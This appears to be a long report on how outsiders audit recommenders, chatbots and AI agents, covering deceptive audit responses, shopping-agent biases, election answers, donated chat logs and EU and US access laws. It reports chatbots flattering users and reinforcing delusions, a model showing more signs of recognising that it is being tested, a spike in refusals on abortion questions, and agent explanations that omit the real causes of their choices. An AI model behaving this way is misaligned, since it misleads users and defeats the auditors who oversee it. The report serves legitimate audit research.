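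Private data helps auditors detect unfairness that a platform is hiding, but it is not always enough. In simulated audits using US census records and photographs of celebrities, the platform could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers increased the audit from 100 questions to 5,000, the amount it could hide fell to zero in one of four cases, predicting whether someone in a photo is smiling. In the other three, some unfairness stayed hidden. Models make few errors when detecting smiles, so a platform's false answers stand out, but on harder tasks they pass for ordinary mistakes.

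Auditing a feed is harder than auditing software that detects smiles, because there is no correct number of dieting videos to check the feed against. The nearest substitute is probably an independent record of what ordinary users receive. If simulated accounts consistently got milder feeds than data donors with similar viewing histories, an auditor would have reason to suspect that the platform treated test accounts differently. This would not be proof, because donors and simulated accounts also differ in other ways.

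A company may need to falsify only a few answers to pass an audit. According to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the number grows with the gap the company has to hide and with the size of the smaller group in the audit. Suppose an auditor submits 500 posts from each of two groups, the filter allows 60% of one group's posts and 50% of the other's, and the rules permit a gap of 5 percentage points. The company could then pass by falsifying 25 of the 1,000 answers. If the smaller group had only 100 posts, 5 false answers would be enough.

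The paper also considers an auditor who mixes in verification questions, whose answers the auditor already knows. If 100 of the 1,000 questions are of this kind and the company can't tell which, a company that gives 25 false answers has about a 7% chance of missing all of them ($0.9^{25}$). With five false answers, the chance is 59%. An auditor with balanced groups is therefore harder to fool and more likely to notice an attempt.

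*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that the platform can't distinguish audit questions from normal traffic. The questions come from the private records of hospitals, employers and other organisations. Each organisation has too few records to audit a language model alone, so they pool their totals. A dishonest auditor working for the platform can then distort the result. In a test with 20 honest auditors, the true fairness gap was −0.23. Adding two dishonest auditors, who invented their totals, moved the pooled estimate into the range that counts as fair, and adding a third made it positive.

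One defence against dishonest auditors collects reports in rounds, limits each auditor's contribution per round, and gives less weight to auditors whose new reports don't fit their earlier ones. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no moderately or very unfair model passed. Models close to the limit remained difficult to judge, and the method assumes that dishonest auditors do not coordinate.

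Research groups that audit feeds could pool their accounts in the same way, and limits on each group's contribution would transfer easily. The consistency check would not transfer easily, because it relies on an honest auditor repeatedly sampling the same questions from the same model. An honest record of a TikTok feed changes from week to week, so the check might wrongly flag those changes as fraud.

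### Whether outputs are enough

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that rigorous audits require more than black-box access, which only lets an auditor submit inputs and observe outputs. They compare it with white-box access to a model's weights and internal calculations, and with what they call outside-the-box access to training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the company's own test results.

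Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so an outsider may easily miss the ones that cause failures. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure, or retrain a copy to see what it is capable of. Auditors who see only outputs also have difficulty testing the parts of a system separately, and the explanations they infer can be wrong. A test that finds a fault may also offer little help in fixing it. The paper concludes that deeper access allows much more scrutiny, and that auditors should state which kind of access they had.

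If a feed contains no Kyrgyz cartoons, the candidate generator may never have proposed any, the ranker may have scored them low, or a filter may have removed them. Each cause calls for a different repair, but an auditor who sees only the feed cannot tell which one applies.

An auditor can show harm without explaining it. If accounts that differ only in what they watched receive very different amounts of weight-loss content, the auditor has established that the recommender responds to viewing, whatever its code looks like. A European Commission official took roughly this view of the tests of TikTok's feed.

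The reply is right about audits that find a problem. A company that treats auditors specially would do so to look better, so the possibility of manipulation is no reason to doubt a damaging result. Manipulation, small samples and holdouts all give good reason to doubt a clean result. Casper and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest when someone wants to declare a system safe. A regulator who only needs to prove a specific harm can often do so without access to the model's weights.

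TikTok switched a safeguard off for a tenth of its American users. Someone with a complete copy of the model could have tested it for months without learning this, because the information was in the company's records of its experiments. The holdout therefore supports the case for access to company records more than the case for access to weights. Senators asked TikTok for a list of every US experiment since 2019 that withheld a safety feature from a control group, and gave it until 1 September 2026 to reply. With the dates and sizes of those groups, auditors could at least work out how many accounts they need to run.

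## Testing AI agents from outside

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take a series of actions to complete a task for a user, such as comparing staplers and buying one. Like a recommender, it chooses among options on someone's behalf, and outsiders usually can't inspect how it does so. They can still give it a task, repeat it with one detail changed, and see whether the agent's choice changes.

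An AI agent consists of a model and the software around it, called a harness, which supplies instructions, tools such as web search, and often a memory of the user. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) varies these parts one at a time and presents the method as an extension of sock-puppet audits. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of ChatGPT logs, likewise builds on earlier research with donated platform data. The other parallels in the table are inferences from how the studies work.

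| Method for recommenders | Version for agents | Who draws the parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated account | Simulated user who gives the agent tasks | Hagar |
| Cloned account | Repeated runs from one restored starting state | Inference, though Hagar compares repeated runs to the identical control accounts in search audits |
| Donated platform history | Donated chat and action logs | Dash and colleagues |
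| Baseline feed | Paired run in which one feature differs | Inference |

### Shopping agents in a mock shop

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), researchers built a mock online shop and asked agents to buy one product for a typical person. The agent received a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products and randomly varying the prices, ratings, review counts and labels. Because the positions were random, a consistent preference for one position must come from the agent.

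They estimated these preferences with a standard model of choice:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

Here $U_j$ is a score for product $j$ that adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews. If position did not matter, each of eight identical products would sell 12.5% of the time. The published estimates imply the following rates instead:

| Position on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
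|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first column | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second column | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third column | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Bottom row, fourth column | 5% | 4% | 12% |

All three models favoured products in the top row but differed in which columns they favoured, so no single position on the page is best for every agent. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%.

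Newer models have replaced all three, so these percentages probably don't describe the agents people use now. The design is still useful because an auditor can rerun it on any model. Sellers could run it too. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description, the product's market share rose by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, although three-quarters of the individual rewrites had no significant effect.

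A shop page can't show how businesses respond to the agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which AI assistants search for businesses and receive proposals from them. Position in the search results had a fairly modest effect, but every model strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive. Even GPT-4.1, which spread its choices most widely, took the first proposal 60% of the time in one scenario and the third 13.3% of the time. Taking the first of several equally good offers doesn't hurt the customer. But if agents also take the first offer when a later one is better, businesses will gain more from answering quickly than from lowering their prices.

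### The number of runs

Suppose an agent chooses between two equivalent products and buys each half the time. An auditor adds a label to one of them and wants to detect a rise in its share from 50% to 60%. The number of runs needed in each arm, with and without the label, is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.25 + 0.24)}{0.01} \approx 384$$

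or about 400. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. A shift half as large, from 50% to 55%, would take about 1,560 runs per arm.

Four hundred runs are practical for an agent that finishes a purchase in minutes. An equivalent test on TikTok would need about 400 accounts per arm, because videos in the same feed are not independent. Agent runs are independent only if each starts from the same state, with nothing carried over from earlier runs.

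Rare harms are hard to rule out. If an agent does nothing harmful in 1,000 runs, its rate of harm could still be as high as 0.3% under the $3/n$ rule from the previous section. In a service that performs 10 million tasks a day, that would be up to 30,000 harmful acts a day. This limit applies only to tasks like the ones tested. An auditor who sees an agent buy staplers 1,000 times without harm learns little about how it handles a bank transfer.

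### Changing one memory

Allouah and colleagues varied what they showed the agent, while Hagar varied the agent's memory of the user. In October 2026, he had six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answer five questions about the US midterm elections, such as which party would win the Senate. For each question, every model received the same ten search results. Nine came from publishers across the political spectrum, and the tenth contained a false claim or conspiracy theory.

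Each model answered each question ten times without a memory and ten times with each of nine short memories, such as "The user identifies as a Republican." That made 3,000 runs. Every run with a memory had a twin with the same model, question and order of search results but no memory, so

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i^{\text{memory}} - Y_i^{\text{no memory}}\right)$$

Here $Y_i$ is the outcome in pair $i$, for example 1 if the answer cited a certain publisher among its first three sources and 0 otherwise.

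A memory that the user likes to read a particular publisher raised the chance of citing that publisher early by 33 to 39 percentage points. The Republican memory moved citations to the right by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. The Democratic memory had no significant effect compared with no memory, perhaps because the models already leaned left. A memory that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk also had no significant effect, which suggests that a memory's content matters, not just its presence.

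The most worrying result came from a memory that the user distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about the integrity of the election. It raised the share of answers citing the false or conspiratorial articles by 6.3 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 cited them in 54% of answers, up from 24%, while OpenAI's three models never cited them.

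This was the only main effect that did not hold up in all of Hagar's checks, and citing a source does not mean endorsing it. The memory also combines distrust with a theory, so the experiment can't show which caused the change. His margins of error reflect variation between repeated runs, but he asked only five questions, so they give little information about other questions.

Restoring the starting state was much easier than cloning a TikTok account. Hagar's software, TRACE, starts each run in a new, temporary workspace. It can also run the conditions in random order, so an unannounced change to a model partway through is unlikely to affect one condition more than another.

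Hagar concludes that agents resemble personalised social media more than traditional search engines, where audits have found relatively little personalisation. His evidence supports this for models in a harness he controls, but he did not test commercial products and warns that his results may not carry over to them.

### Chatbots on elections

Several groups have tested the chatbots that voters use, mostly by asking questions with known answers. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models about voting in ten US states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 responses in June 2026. For each state they wrote 15 ordinary questions, on subjects such as registration, and five leading questions based on disputed or misleading claims. Analysts checked the answers to the ordinary questions against official information.

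In English, 71% of those answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. The models handled the leading questions better, and none affirmed a misleading claim in more than 4% of its English answers. GPT-5.5 scored highest on ordinary English questions (89%), followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash (84%). With 150 answers each, chance could explain the difference between those two, but not their lead over the other four, which scored between 61% and 66%.

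The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots in October 2026 and found that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. A test by Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

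The groups used different questions, chatbots and scoring rules, so these figures don't show that chatbots improved between May and October. The English results from De la Fuente and colleagues alone give an error rate of either 12% or 29%, depending on whether incomplete answers count as errors.

Anthropic responded to the October test that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website.

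### The paid interface and the product

A developer interface, or API, lets a program send prompts to a model for a fee, which makes large audits of chatbots and agents much easier than audits of TikTok's app. De la Fuente and colleagues used an API for five of their six models. But the website or app that people use may add hidden instructions, filters and memory, so it can behave differently from the API.

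In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with their websites. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts to both within seconds of each other, with memory off and a fresh browser profile for every trial. On nine standard tests, the API versions scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher than the websites.

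On some tests the gap was far larger. One test presents the same personal conflict from each person's side and checks whether the model sides with the user both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28 points better on it through the API than on the website. An auditor using only the API would have greatly understated how much the product flatters its users.

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour by adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' hidden instructions to the API prompts. For the models they could test this way, the average size of the accuracy gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. They could not confirm that each API and website ran the same version of a model, so different versions may explain some of the gap, but either way the API results did not describe how the websites behaved. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026)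 similarly notes that the behaviour of closed chatbots also depends on internal systems such as safety classifiers.

Wang and colleagues connect this to platform audits, where the way researchers get access also shapes what they measure. For example, likes and follows were missing from TikTok's records of Mosnar and colleagues' audit.

Testing the website instead is slower, and the company's terms may restrict automated browsing. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours. At that pace, the 800 runs in the shopping example would take about 16 hours even if each needed only one query.

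### Simulated users in long conversations

Auditors need to ask more than one question to see how a chatbot behaves as a conversation develops. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an AI model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. It held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half through the API and half through the chat interface, where research assistants copied every message by hand. The research assistants then rated each reply for behaviour such as flattering the user, reinforcing a delusion or referring the user to help.

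ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, while ChatGPT-5 showed somewhat more in the chat interface. Auditors therefore can't correct API results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

In the chat interface, the two models referred the user to outside help about equally often overall. ChatGPT-4o did so most often around the fourth turn and less often afterwards, while ChatGPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. Audits that stopped at different turns could therefore rank the models differently.

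The sample is small, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the two human raters agreed only moderately. Kirgis and colleagues also did not calibrate their simulated user against real conversations. The differences between interfaces are therefore more reliable than the absolute rates, because the same simulated user took part in every conversation.

### Donated chats

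Karnam, who had led the study of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube exports, used the same legal right to collect ChatGPT histories. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people in the United States and four EU countries. The participants donated 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, containing 825,000 turns (a turn is one message and its reply).

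GPT-4o labelled who was steering each conversation. ChatGPT had suggested a direction that the user then followed in 18.3% of turns, and one that the user did not follow in another 24.6%. These logs can therefore separate two quantities that a YouTube watch history mixes together:

$$P(\text{followed}) = P(\text{suggested}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{suggested}) = 42.9\% \times 42.7\% \approx 18.3\%$$

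A chat log contains both sides of the exchange, so it records suggestions the user ignored, which many platform exports omit. But an auditor can't tell from the log whether a suggestion the user followed changed what they wanted or matched what they were about to ask.

The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Longer conversations could explain part of that rise. If users followed a suggestion in 10% of turns, the chance that they followed at least one would be 10% in a one-turn conversation and 41% in a five-turn conversation.

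The 300 donors were not typical users, because the researchers accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that a separate donation drive collected the histories of 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. This drive helps to correct the usual focus on the United States and Europe.

Whether people donate their data can also depend on their well-being. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated chats from Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, with study participants who did not. Donors had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate, as were the app's most intensive users. The researchers used survey answers from both groups to adjust for these differences.

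Some studies seek out people who have come to harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Such a study can describe how these conversations go but can't estimate how common they are.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) combines donated records with a controlled study. The researchers kept 145 of 553 donated conversations from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, after removing role-play and very short exchanges. In the controlled study, they collected 386 conversations from 110 people who talked to a chatbot once a week for four weeks. The donated conversations came from real products but didn't include the settings behind each character, whereas the researchers chose the model and instructions for the controlled study. Auditors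 of AI agents could combine the same two methods.

### Logs of actions

An agent's log should include what it did as well as what it wrote. Programming agents are the easiest to study because some of their work happens in public. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with programming agents, including 2 million actions such as editing a file or running a command. The developers all chose to publish their logs, so they were probably early adopters. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) studied 20,574 sessions, combining part of this collection with chat histories that developers had stored in public projects.

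*AgentLogs* (2026) argues that voluntary logging of this kind favours sessions that went well. The paper instead uses logs from GitHub, a code-sharing site that displays its cloud agents' sessions on public projects. Developers did not have to opt in, which removes one source of bias, but the sample still excludes private projects, where a company would keep its most sensitive code.

An agent that answers email or moves money in someone's private account leaves no public trail. If it pays the wrong person, the user may notice, but an outside auditor won't. Auditors can look for the same failure using simulated users and test accounts, but only in situations they have thought of. For these agents, donated action logs would be more useful than donated chats, but harder to collect because they also contain other people's messages and payments.

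### Memory and the typical user

Memory adds to the problem because it makes each user's agent different. Dash and colleagues studied 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 people in the *Bowling with ChatGPT* collection. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request. They identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests worded differently, but that is unlikely to change the overall finding. About half of the entries contained psychological information, such as a user's fears or goals, and 35% of the people had health information in memory.

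Hagar's experiment shows that even one sentence of this kind can change which sources an agent cites. Results from an agent with an empty memory therefore describe what a new user would get, and may not apply to anyone who has used the product for a year. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their election test, in which every question came from a user with no history.

Auditors could load donated memories, with identifying details removed, into paired runs. Real memories would show how much answers differ across users, and removing one entry at a time would show which entries cause the differences. Hagar recommends testing with longer and messier memories, but the idea of getting them from donors is an inference.

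### Unannounced changes

Companies can change a model without changing its name. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in October 2025 and compared the results with another team's August test of the same interface, which used the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. The interface's name hadn't changed, so an auditor who still relied on the August result would have described the model's behaviour incorrectly.

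Shopping agents show the same instability. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favoring products in the bottom row of Allouah and colleagues' test shop to favoring those in the top row. Google had at least announced the new version.

Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, conclude that researchers should ask models the same questions every day or week and keep the answers. They base this partly on the history of social media, where researchers could not rely on companies for data. Their system queries models about hundreds of subjects each week. In September 2025, it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer questions about abortion while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication. Refusals returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that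 the timing does not prove a cause.

Auditors can monitor models on a large scale through an API. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They collected over 16 million responses, according to Kulp (2025). The traits that models associated with the candidates shifted over time.

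If an agent searches the web, its answers can also change because the web has changed. An auditor could ask the same question with live search and with saved search results, as Hagar did. If the answers changed in both cases, that would suggest a change in the model or its instructions. If they changed only with live search, that would suggest a change in the search engine or the web. This test would not show whether the company treats some users differently, for example by withholding a safeguard from a holdout group.

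### Tasks without a right answer

Choosing a baseline is harder for agents than for most feeds. Claude Sonnet 4 picked a Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time when asked for a good fitness watch in a mock shop, while the other two models tested there picked it about 25% of the time. Neither figure is wrong, because people want different things from a watch. A paired run can show that position or a label affects the choice, but not which watch the agent should have bought.

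Auditors can avoid this problem by building tasks with one correct answer. Allouah and colleagues offered agents a set of products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, and GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. For open-ended tasks, the sensible baseline again depends on the audit's purpose. A user deciding whether to let an agent shop for them needs to compare its choices with what they would have bought themselves, while a competition regulator may care more about how sales would divide between brands if everyone used the same agent.

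Agents may also recognise an artificial task as a test. OpenAI's November 2026 system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

### Asking the agent why

Auditors can ask an agent to explain its choices, which they can't do with a TikTok feed. Allouah and colleagues instructed the shopping agent to explain its criteria before buying and to compare the products on them. An auditor can read hundreds of such explanations for ideas about what to test next.

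An agent's explanations are weak evidence of what caused its choices. Le Merrer and Trédan proved that a single explanation can't establish a service's honesty. Their proof applies to a company that lies, but an agent's explanation can also be incomplete without any intent to deceive. For example, an agent might say it chose a watch in the top row because of "its high rating". If it buys a different watch when the auditor moves the first one to the bottom, the rating was not the whole reason for its choice.

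The auditor can ask the agent to explain its choice in both halves of a paired run and count how often the explanations mention the feature that changed. If moving a product changes 20% of purchases but the agents almost never mention position, their explanations are a poor guide to how position affects their choices. Logs of tool use are more reliable for some questions, such as whether an agent opened the pages before it claimed to have compared them.

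## Legal access to chatbots and AI agents

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, applying the rules it had used for recommenders to an AI chatbot for the first time. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* now reports 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, 54% more than a year earlier.

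### OpenAI's new duties

OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, pay for a yearly independent audit, publish an archive of its advertisements and give researchers access to data. These duties begin four months after the Commission notified OpenAI. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (PPC Land, 2026) gives the start date as the end of December, while *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) gives it as January 2027.

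It must also assess risks before it launches any function likely to have a critical effect on them. Slaughter and May expect this to be harder for AI companies than for older platforms, because AI companies change their models often and have little guidance. If every model update counted as a new function, OpenAI would have to write assessments throughout the year. If no updates counted, it could change how ChatGPT answers questions about an election and not assess the change until the next annual report.

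Vetted researchers will be able to request non-public data about risks in the EU, such as data on how ChatGPT selects and cites news sources. OpenAI's EU base is in Dublin, so these requests will go to the Irish regulator that refused Goanta and Iamnitchi.

Researchers can also request ChatGPT's publicly accessible data without being vetted, but there may not be much of it. Most conversations are private, and Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) point out in *Between search and platform* that even conversations shared by link do not appear in any searchable directory. Answers that ChatGPT writes for a test account probably don't count as public either, and the same goes for a feed that TikTok builds for one.

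### Chat without search, and agents that buy

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts, "including by searching the web" (Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT searches the web to answer 46% of queries. If that is still about right, a reading that covers only answers using web search would exclude more than half of queries.

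One argument for the narrow reading is that the DSA defines a search engine as a service for searching "in principle, all websites", and a model that answers from its training does not search any. The DSA also counts people as users of a search engine only if they see information it has indexed. Lorente and Gardhouse favour a broad reading but accept that this wording is a problem for it. Another argument for the narrow reading is that the Commission has designated parts of apps before. It designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, and WhatsApp for its Channels feature, according to PPC Land.

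The main argument for the broad reading comes from Article 34, which requires companies to assess risks from a service and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could be a related system. If so, researchers could request data about it too, because their right to data covers the same risks. ChatGPT also starts searches automatically, so one conversation can move in and out of the narrow definition.

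Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that a model trained on much of the web serves the same purpose as a search engine even when it is offline. That stretches the definition far, since it would also cover a model running offline on someone's laptop. The argument about related systems is better because it only requires chat and search to be closely connected parts of one product, which they are.

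Agents are harder to classify under the law, and the Commission has not published a position on them. The table applies the wording of the law to some examples, so its last two rows are inferences.

| Function | For inclusion | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with web search | It searches the web, and the DSA allows results "in any format" | Little, since the Commission has decided this |
| Chat without search | It may be a related system | It searches no websites |
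| Agent that compares products online and buys one | It has to search and rank before it buys | A payment is not a search result |
| Agent that sorts a user's email | It may share a model and memory with search | It searches one private inbox |

OpenAI could also come under the rules for platforms. Paying users can build custom versions of ChatGPT and publish them for others to find, and Lorente and Gardhouse argue that this makes ChatGPT an online platform as well as a search engine. But OpenAI does not publish how many people in the EU use these versions, so outsiders can't tell whether they pass the threshold of 45 million users.

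### AlgorithmWatch's request to Google

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, because they are part of a search engine that the Commission had already designated. Google submitted a risk assessment for them before their EU launch, according to MLex's *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA*.

In October 2025, in the first week of the new access rules, AlgorithmWatch applied to the German coordinator for access to Google's data. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read only Google's AI summary. The group argues in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* that these summaries could take away the readers that news sites depend on. Harm to media pluralism is one of the risks the DSA covers.

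Vermeulen and Lemoine's statement that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access for this research appears to be premature. AlgorithmWatch describes only a request, and Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, quotes a Commission official saying in May that no researcher had obtained access. That was still the case when Weller spoke in September. AlgorithmWatch has therefore shown how to frame a request about AI answers, but not that such a request can succeed.

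The two numbers it asked for would also not isolate the effect of the summaries. Suppose people click through to a website on 30% of searches with a summary and 50% of searches without one. Some of that gap could exist because Google may show summaries mostly for questions that a sentence can answer, where fewer people would have clicked anyway. Google could measure the effect by withholding summaries from a random group of users and comparing their clicks with everyone else's.

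An outside study by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen found that Google's search summaries cut clicks to publishers by 40% and did not measurably improve how users rated the search, according to Radsch (2026) in *No Cure Without Evidence?*. Google's records could still show which European publishers lose the most.

Legal access could also let auditors explain changes that they can otherwise only observe. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch received summaries from Google that named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor, months after he had left office. By late October, it was seeing fewer summaries on politics. In the meantime, it had joined a complaint to the German regulator, but it could not tell whether Google was responding to the complaint or had changed the system for another reason.

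### Rules written for AI models

The EU's AI Act regulates the models themselves, and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through an API or to the source code. These experts work on the Commission's behalf, and researchers can't apply for access to study their own questions. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026.

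Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. After release, they also agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to three things:

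- the most capable version of the model on the market
- its written reasoning, if there is any
- the version with the fewest safeguards

The signatories promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not misuse people's data, disrupt the service or endanger the public. A company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

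Many auditors of recommenders would have welcomed this protection, but the companies set the criteria and choose the evaluators. The code also focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It might cover a study of whether a chatbot manipulates voters, but not one of which staplers an agent buys.

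California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and to report, when they release a new frontier model, how they assessed catastrophic risks and how much they involved outside evaluators. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by reporting that. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. They can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify what they remove.

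SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so the definition does not cover a partisan skew in a chatbot's answers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach but allows only 72 hours to report incidents.

| Rules | Who gets access | To what | Do independent researchers have a right of their own? |
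|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 40 | Regulators and vetted researchers | Company data relevant to systemic risks in the EU | Yes |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office and experts it appoints | Documents, the model, source code | No |
| EU code of practice | Evaluators the company selects | Model versions and written reasoning | No, but those selected get some protection |
| California's SB 53 | The public and a state agency | Published summaries, incident reports | No |

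Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* notes that the DSA's duties do not correspond exactly to the AI Act's. This mismatch affects auditors because the DSA gives researchers a right to data but not to a test version of the model, and the code offers test versions only to people the company picks. An auditor investigating why an agent prefers certain shops would want both the data and a test version.

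### Protected testing and standing audits

Most outside researchers therefore test chatbots and agents as ordinary customers, under terms of service that may restrict what they do. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI companies commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue doesn't help much if the company has closed their accounts.

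*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) draws on software security, where companies have long invited outsiders to report bugs. It proposes standard flaw reports with rules for researchers to follow, disclosure programmes at AI companies that cover more than security bugs and include legal protection, and a shared system for passing reports on to everyone affected. The shared system matters because the same flaw often appears in several companies' models, so a report to one company can leave the others exposed.

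Companies have reason to worry that attackers would call themselves researchers. A program that sends thousands of requests for dangerous instructions looks much the same whoever runs it. Companies could ask researchers to register first, but they would then know which accounts belong to auditors and could treat them differently. If an independent body instead reviewed suspensions afterwards, auditors would not have to identify themselves in advance, but some honest audits would be interrupted. The security objection is weak for tests of shopping or election answers, which involve nothing dangerous.

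Protection for testers doesn't give them access to internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes regular third-party audits of AI developers, in which auditors have secure access to non-public information. It describes four levels of assurance, from limited reviews of particular systems to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company.

Deeper access creates larger risks. A copy of a model's weights would be valuable to thieves and competitors, and user logs contain private conversations. Auditors can reduce both risks by working on the company's premises or in a secure environment like those used for sensitive data under the DSA. Neither risk justifies withholding information such as the date of a model update, which reveals little to a competitor and identifies no user.

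Cost is a further objection. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites estimates that complying with the DSA costs a single large platform from $150 million to €260 million a year. Those figures cover far more than audits, but they are a reason to limit such duties to the largest developers.

Auditors also depend on whoever pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that checked their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Rechecking might work less well for AI agents, because their safety is harder to measure than pollution. But regulators could copy the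 random assignment and central fund.

### Records an agent auditor would need

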